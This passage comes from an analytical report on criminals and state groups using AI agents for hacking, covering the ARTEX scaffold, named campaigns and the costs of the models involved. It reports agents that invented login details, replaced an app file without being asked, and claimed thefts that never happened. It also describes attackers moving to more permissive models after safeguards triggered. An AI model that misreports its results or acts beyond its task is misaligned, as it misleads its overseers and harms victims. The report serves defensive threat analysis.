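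Developers could also stop publishing their best weights. Woodward and Rogoyski note that US companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models but Chinese companies now lead. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all kept their next models closed, to earn more from them or because their government told them to, the lag would grow even if those models were excellent. All of them would have to do this, because attackers need only one developer to publish its best weights.

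The lag could shrink if developers train new models on the outputs of closed ones, a method called distillation. This is usually much cheaper than discovering how to produce those outputs from scratch. The hacking experiments with Qwen3 models partly used this method.

Distillation may work less well for hacking than for ordinary programming, which The Decoder suggests could explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. This is possibly because closed models refuse or block many requests for exploits, leaving few examples to copy. Competitors also have few chances to collect outputs from a model that only selected organisations can use, such as Mythos Preview. Safeguards and restricted access may therefore delay open-weight models in catching up, as well as preventing direct misuse. The delay will be shorter if Anthropic is right that hacking skill comes largely from general improvements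 in coding and reasoning, because competitors can copy those from sessions that don't involve hacking.

Attackers can shorten the delay further by improving a published model themselves. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker with the weights could build a better scaffold or fine-tune the model on successful attacks, as the Princeton-led group did.

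## When attackers have used these models

An attacker has to get a model, connect it to hacking tools and choose a target, so misuse begins some time after a release. Measuring that delay requires four dates: the model's release, its first recorded malicious use, the day investigators discovered that use, and the day they made it public. News stories often give only the last of these, which makes attackers look slower than they are.

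### The GTG-1002 campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign that it named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Many people consider it the first reported spying campaign run largely by AI, according to teiss' *When AI becomes the attacker*. The article dates the investigation to September 2025, roughly two months before the public heard about the campaign. The attackers used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation.

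Some security researchers outside Anthropic were sceptical. The company hadn't published the server addresses, malicious files or other traces that would have let them check its account. The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret, because a model can send thousands of routine commands while a person makes the few choices that decide whether the attack succeeds. Anthropic said Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and made up login details, so somebody had to check its work.

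Anthropic named the tool but not the model version. If it was Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, the attackers had it for about six weeks at most before investigators noticed. If it was Claude Opus 4, released in May, they could have had it for almost four months.

### From release to recorded use

Investigators have named the model more precisely in a few later cases. *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026), by the Israeli security company Check Point, says one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, reaching tax records, patient files and electoral infrastructure. A later Check Point report (2026) says the operator used Claude Code to break in and explore the networks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data and assign follow-up work. The AI tools ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

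In autumn 2026, an attacker stole customer data from South Korean financial companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and ran GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in additional Claude Code sessions. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money.

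| Case and model | Model released | First recorded use | Use discovered | Published | Release to recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Claude (version not named) | Unknown | By September 2025 | September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Unknown |
| Mexican agencies, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Late December 2025 | Not stated | By spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| South Korean banks, Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Late September 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 6–7 weeks |
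| South Korean banks, GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Late September 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 3–8 weeks |
| Criminal's attack console, Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Not stated | By 9 November 2026 | By 9 November 2026 | Under 7 weeks |

Every delay in the last column is an upper bound, because somebody may have misused the model earlier without getting caught. The longest delay, eight months for GPT-4.1 in the Mexican case, is therefore the least informative. It shows only that nobody has documented an earlier attack with that model. The shorter delays are more informative, because they indicate that attackers can start using a new model within about six weeks, which is less than the usual wait for the developer's next release.

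A victim who discovers an attack may still never learn which model the attacker used. The security company Kaspersky investigated a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which the model ran on the attackers' own server. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately also leaves no record with a provider. Genians, a South Korean security company, has found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky has experimented with models on its own machines.

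Investigators have mostly identified models when attackers were careless. The evidence in the Mexican case came from servers the attacker controlled, and the South Korean attacker left directories of session histories open to anyone. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that those directories had been exposed since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published. More careful attackers are probably missing from the table.

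### Restricted access and stolen accounts

Developers have tried to delay attackers' access to their strongest hacking models. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra more widely, but with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests, and limits its full cyber skills to a small group of testers. These restrictions are meant to let defenders use the models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. If open-weight models catch up four to seven months later, the restrictions give defenders roughly that much time, and organisations that are slow to install the fixes benefit less.

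None of the attackers in the table used Mythos Preview or Astra. This is weak evidence that the restrictions work, because both models are recent and the table wouldn't include hidden use.

Attackers have clearly been able to get ordinary commercial accounts, since GTG-1002 and the Mexican operator both used them for real break-ins. Safeguards did hinder at least one criminal using Claude Opus 5.5. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that they were triggered while Check Point was observing, and that the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The criminal lost the use of a very strong model, but the campaign continued.

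Attackers also steal other people's access to AI models. InfoCom's *Νέα έκθεση της Check Point Research για τον τριπλό ρόλο του AI* (2026) reports that one operation collected almost 3,000 AI account logins and API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service, from more than 1,700 systems in seven weeks. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign, found by Amazon, in which AI agents searched for keys and used the stolen ones to pay for the computing they needed to find more. Amazon observed the campaign through decoy systems and couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

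A stolen key normally gives the thief only the access its owner had. A key from an ordinary Astra customer would still come with the public safeguards, so a thief who wanted the unrestricted model would have to steal a key from one of the few approved testers. Stolen keys weaken bans and billing as defences much more than they weaken restricted access.

### ARTEX

Most of what is publicly known about criminals and spies using AI agents comes from one piece of software, ARTEX. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 released it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in late July 2026. He intended it for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX is a scaffold with no model of its own. Users can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi.

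An ARTEX user first sets the targets, according to Microsoft's description in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). One model then breaks the job into objectives that the software can check, and "planner" and "worker" agents take turns devising and carrying out the attack. The agents record what they learn in a shared graph, and a "reporter" agent writes up the results with instructions for reproducing them. Microsoft emphasises that ARTEX adds no new attack techniques and relies on common tools.

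Attackers took about a month at most to adopt the scaffold. The FBI's notice of 13 November dates malicious use to "at least August", and iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, using it since late August. Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike described the South Korean attacks, and denied any part in them. By then other people had copies, which made the scaffold as hard to recall as published weights. By late November the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants.

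Nobody knows how many criminals use ARTEX. The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 is a count of control panels that were publicly reachable over the internet in early November. Check Point found 1,608. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465, but Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) notes that about 650 of them sat in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves around 815 that look distinct. Some presumably belong to legitimate testers. About a tenth of the hosts Censys found were also running another program that it classes as a threat. But sensible operators would hide their control panels, so the total is probably higher than any of these counts.

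Known users range from petty criminals to intelligence services. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). On 25 November, Microsoft named two North Korean groups and four Chinese ones that had used ARTEX. One of the Chinese groups was Salt Typhoon, which is best known for breaking into American telephone companies.

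### How many organisations did the attackers enter?

Press reports disagree about the two largest ARTEX campaigns, partly because they treat attempts as break-ins.

In October, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state took over credentials belonging to ConnectWise, whose software backs up its customers' Microsoft 365 data. The credentials worked in the customers' accounts, which Microsoft calls tenants. News reports on the FBI's notice differ on what followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) refers to attempted sign-ins.

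The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes a Microsoft post saying that Storm-0940 used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". The best evidence of access comes from Huntress, a security company with customers among the victims. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later it had found activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, and more than 300 successful sign-ins. The full extent of the access is unknown, and Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the intruder took any data.

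AI may also have contributed less to this attack than the headlines suggested. The attack depended on stolen credentials, and nobody has explained how the group stole them. Huntress saw the attackers go through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this looked like "a script working from a target list". The group's automated password guessing peaked at 2,900 attempts a minute, but none of its more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts succeeded, and lockouts blocked almost 98% of them. In several other attacks, though, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours.

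The other disputed campaign began on 17 October, when a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda started using ARTEX. Over 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. Some reports say it broke into nine of them and others say about 140, but both numbers come from CrowdStrike. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that nine is the confirmed minimum, because at nine organisations the company confirmed what the attackers did after getting in. There they installed a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return. The larger figure, about 70% of the targets, is a plausible estimate of the total, but it includes organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the intrusion worked.

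### Old weaknesses at greater speed

Even the minimum would be a lot of work for one operator in 11 days. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's counter-adversary operations, said a human hacker usually types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. When one approach failed, the agents tried another. An operator still supervised them and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

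The methods were familiar. At a Greek government body, the operator gave an agent a directory exported from the mail server in 2022. It contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. The agent used them to forge an administrator's pass and read people's email, where it found settings for connecting to the internal network. It got in with those settings and a key that the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024.

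This intrusion shows how an attacker can supply knowledge that a frozen model lacks. The most valuable information about the target was in old stolen files, which no amount of training would have put in the model's weights. The operator added that information to the context, and the model had the general skill to use it.

In the case Kaspersky reported, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source scaffold, but broke in by hand through a database server. They spent about a day looking around and then went quiet for two weeks. Once they brought in the agent, it secured its foothold within two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, moving to other machines, collecting passwords and exporting a database took less than an hour. The attackers gained control of the network's administrator accounts three to four days after bringing in the agent. These were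 live networks rather than a cyber range, although educational institutions are often poorly defended.

Meyers told Korean reporters that AI had mainly increased the speed and scale of existing methods, and that defenders with good monitoring can still catch such attacks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. The FBI likewise describes ARTEX as noisy, and says it is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. A company might once have left such a system unsecured without being attacked because no hacker had time to try it, but an agent that costs a few dollars to run can try them all.

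### What the exposed consoles recorded

Ten ARTEX consoles were so badly configured that they exposed their entire databases, which let Check Point see what the operators asked for and what they got. These consoles may not be typical, because they made up only about 0.6% of the 1,608 live consoles Check Point counted and their owners were careless.

One operator wanted the certificates that developers use to sign iPhone apps. These certificates can be resold. Agents running in two consoles spent about two weeks attacking ten services that distribute unofficial apps, while the operator mostly asked for progress updates. The agents collected more than 300 certificates with their passwords, then tested each one and found that only three still worked. The operation processed about 36 billion tokens, and Check Point estimated the cost of the models at $700 to $1,500. That comes to between $233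 and $500 per usable certificate.

Another operator pointed the agents at 13 sites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games. In about five days, the agents took more than 190,000 sets of login details, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). Some of the servers kept these details in plain files that anyone could open over the internet. In a sample, about 3.3% of the logins still worked, which would mean roughly 6,000 working logins in total.

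The most ambitious operator set 292 objectives for stealing cryptocurrency and let the agents run for four days, but made no money. The agents sent 400,791 messages, reported 230 security findings, and broke into databases. One found credentials for the storage behind a cryptocurrency service's iPhone apps. Without being told to, it worked out that it could tamper with the apps customers downloaded, and replaced a file to prove it. Some agents reported thefts because a server had replied "success" to their request, but those thefts had never happened and the attacker's wallet was empty.

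Many hacking tests report whether a model has captured the flag, but these agents had to assess their own success. They could detect that a command had worked, but not whether it had achieved anything. This supports Patel's milder claim that models become more impressive faster than they become useful. The other two campaigns are evidence against a strong version of that claim, because both took little human effort and produced something a criminal could sell.

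### Why attackers chose cheap models

The models in the ten databases were mostly Chinese, and the most common were from DeepSeek's Flash family, which are built to be fast and cheap. American models appeared on three of the ten consoles. The FBI also found that DeepSeek Flash models dominated, which it attributed to their balance of capability and cost and their lack of visible safeguards. Vapor Panda, an experienced espionage group, also relied mainly on DeepSeek, although CrowdStrike couldn't identify the second commercial model the group used.

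Price matters because agents use so many tokens. A single Vapor Panda intrusion consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost roughly $27 to $58 at the rate implied by Check Point's estimate. The certificate campaign used 36 billion tokens. At the price AISI calculated for Claude Opus 4.6, they would have cost over $30,000, a very high price for three certificates, although a stronger model might have needed fewer tokens.

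TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, had seen the same preference before the autumn attacks. The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks* reports that TeamT5 thought hackers wanted Western models but found their safeguards too much trouble. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using the stronger Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. Even so, Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work.

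These choices suggest that the latest jump in skill may matter less to most attackers than a low price, weak safeguards and a scaffold that someone else has built. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. The attackers weren't using the best models, so a jump in those models' skill doesn't explain the rise. The spread of ARTEX is a likelier cause, though CrowdStrike had also become better at recognising ARTEX by then.

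But the cheap models also came from retraining. DeepSeek v4.1-flash and GLM-5.3 were both released in 2026, and a cheap model from autumn 2026 can do things that only the most expensive models could a year or two earlier. GLM-5.3-Flash's $20 Chrome exploit is one example. Ordinary criminals get each advance later, once a developer sells something similar for a fraction of the price. On this view, attackers ignore the newest models only because the last few rounds of progress have become so cheap.

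HexStrike AI, an earlier scaffold, offers a rough comparison. It appeared in 2025 and connects models to more than 150 security tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* reported that criminals were discussing how to use it against new flaws within about a week of the flaws' disclosure. So a free scaffold and willing attackers both existed a year before ARTEX. Yet Meyers described Vapor Panda's campaign as the first time CrowdStrike had seen a state group use AI agents at such a scale. ARTEX may be better designed, but better cheap models probably made much of the difference. GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, completed an average of fewer than two of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and it is hard to imagine any scaffold making it as capable as Vapor Panda's agent.

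Researchers could find out how much each contributed by running ARTEX on the same practice network with cheap models of different ages. Price may already be less of a barrier to attackers. The agents that stole the iPhone certificates in October used Kimi models as well as DeepSeek's. Spider's Web, which reported Check Point's findings, doesn't specify which Kimi models they used. If K3 was among them, criminals were using it within about three months of its release, even though TeamT5 thought hackers couldn't afford it.
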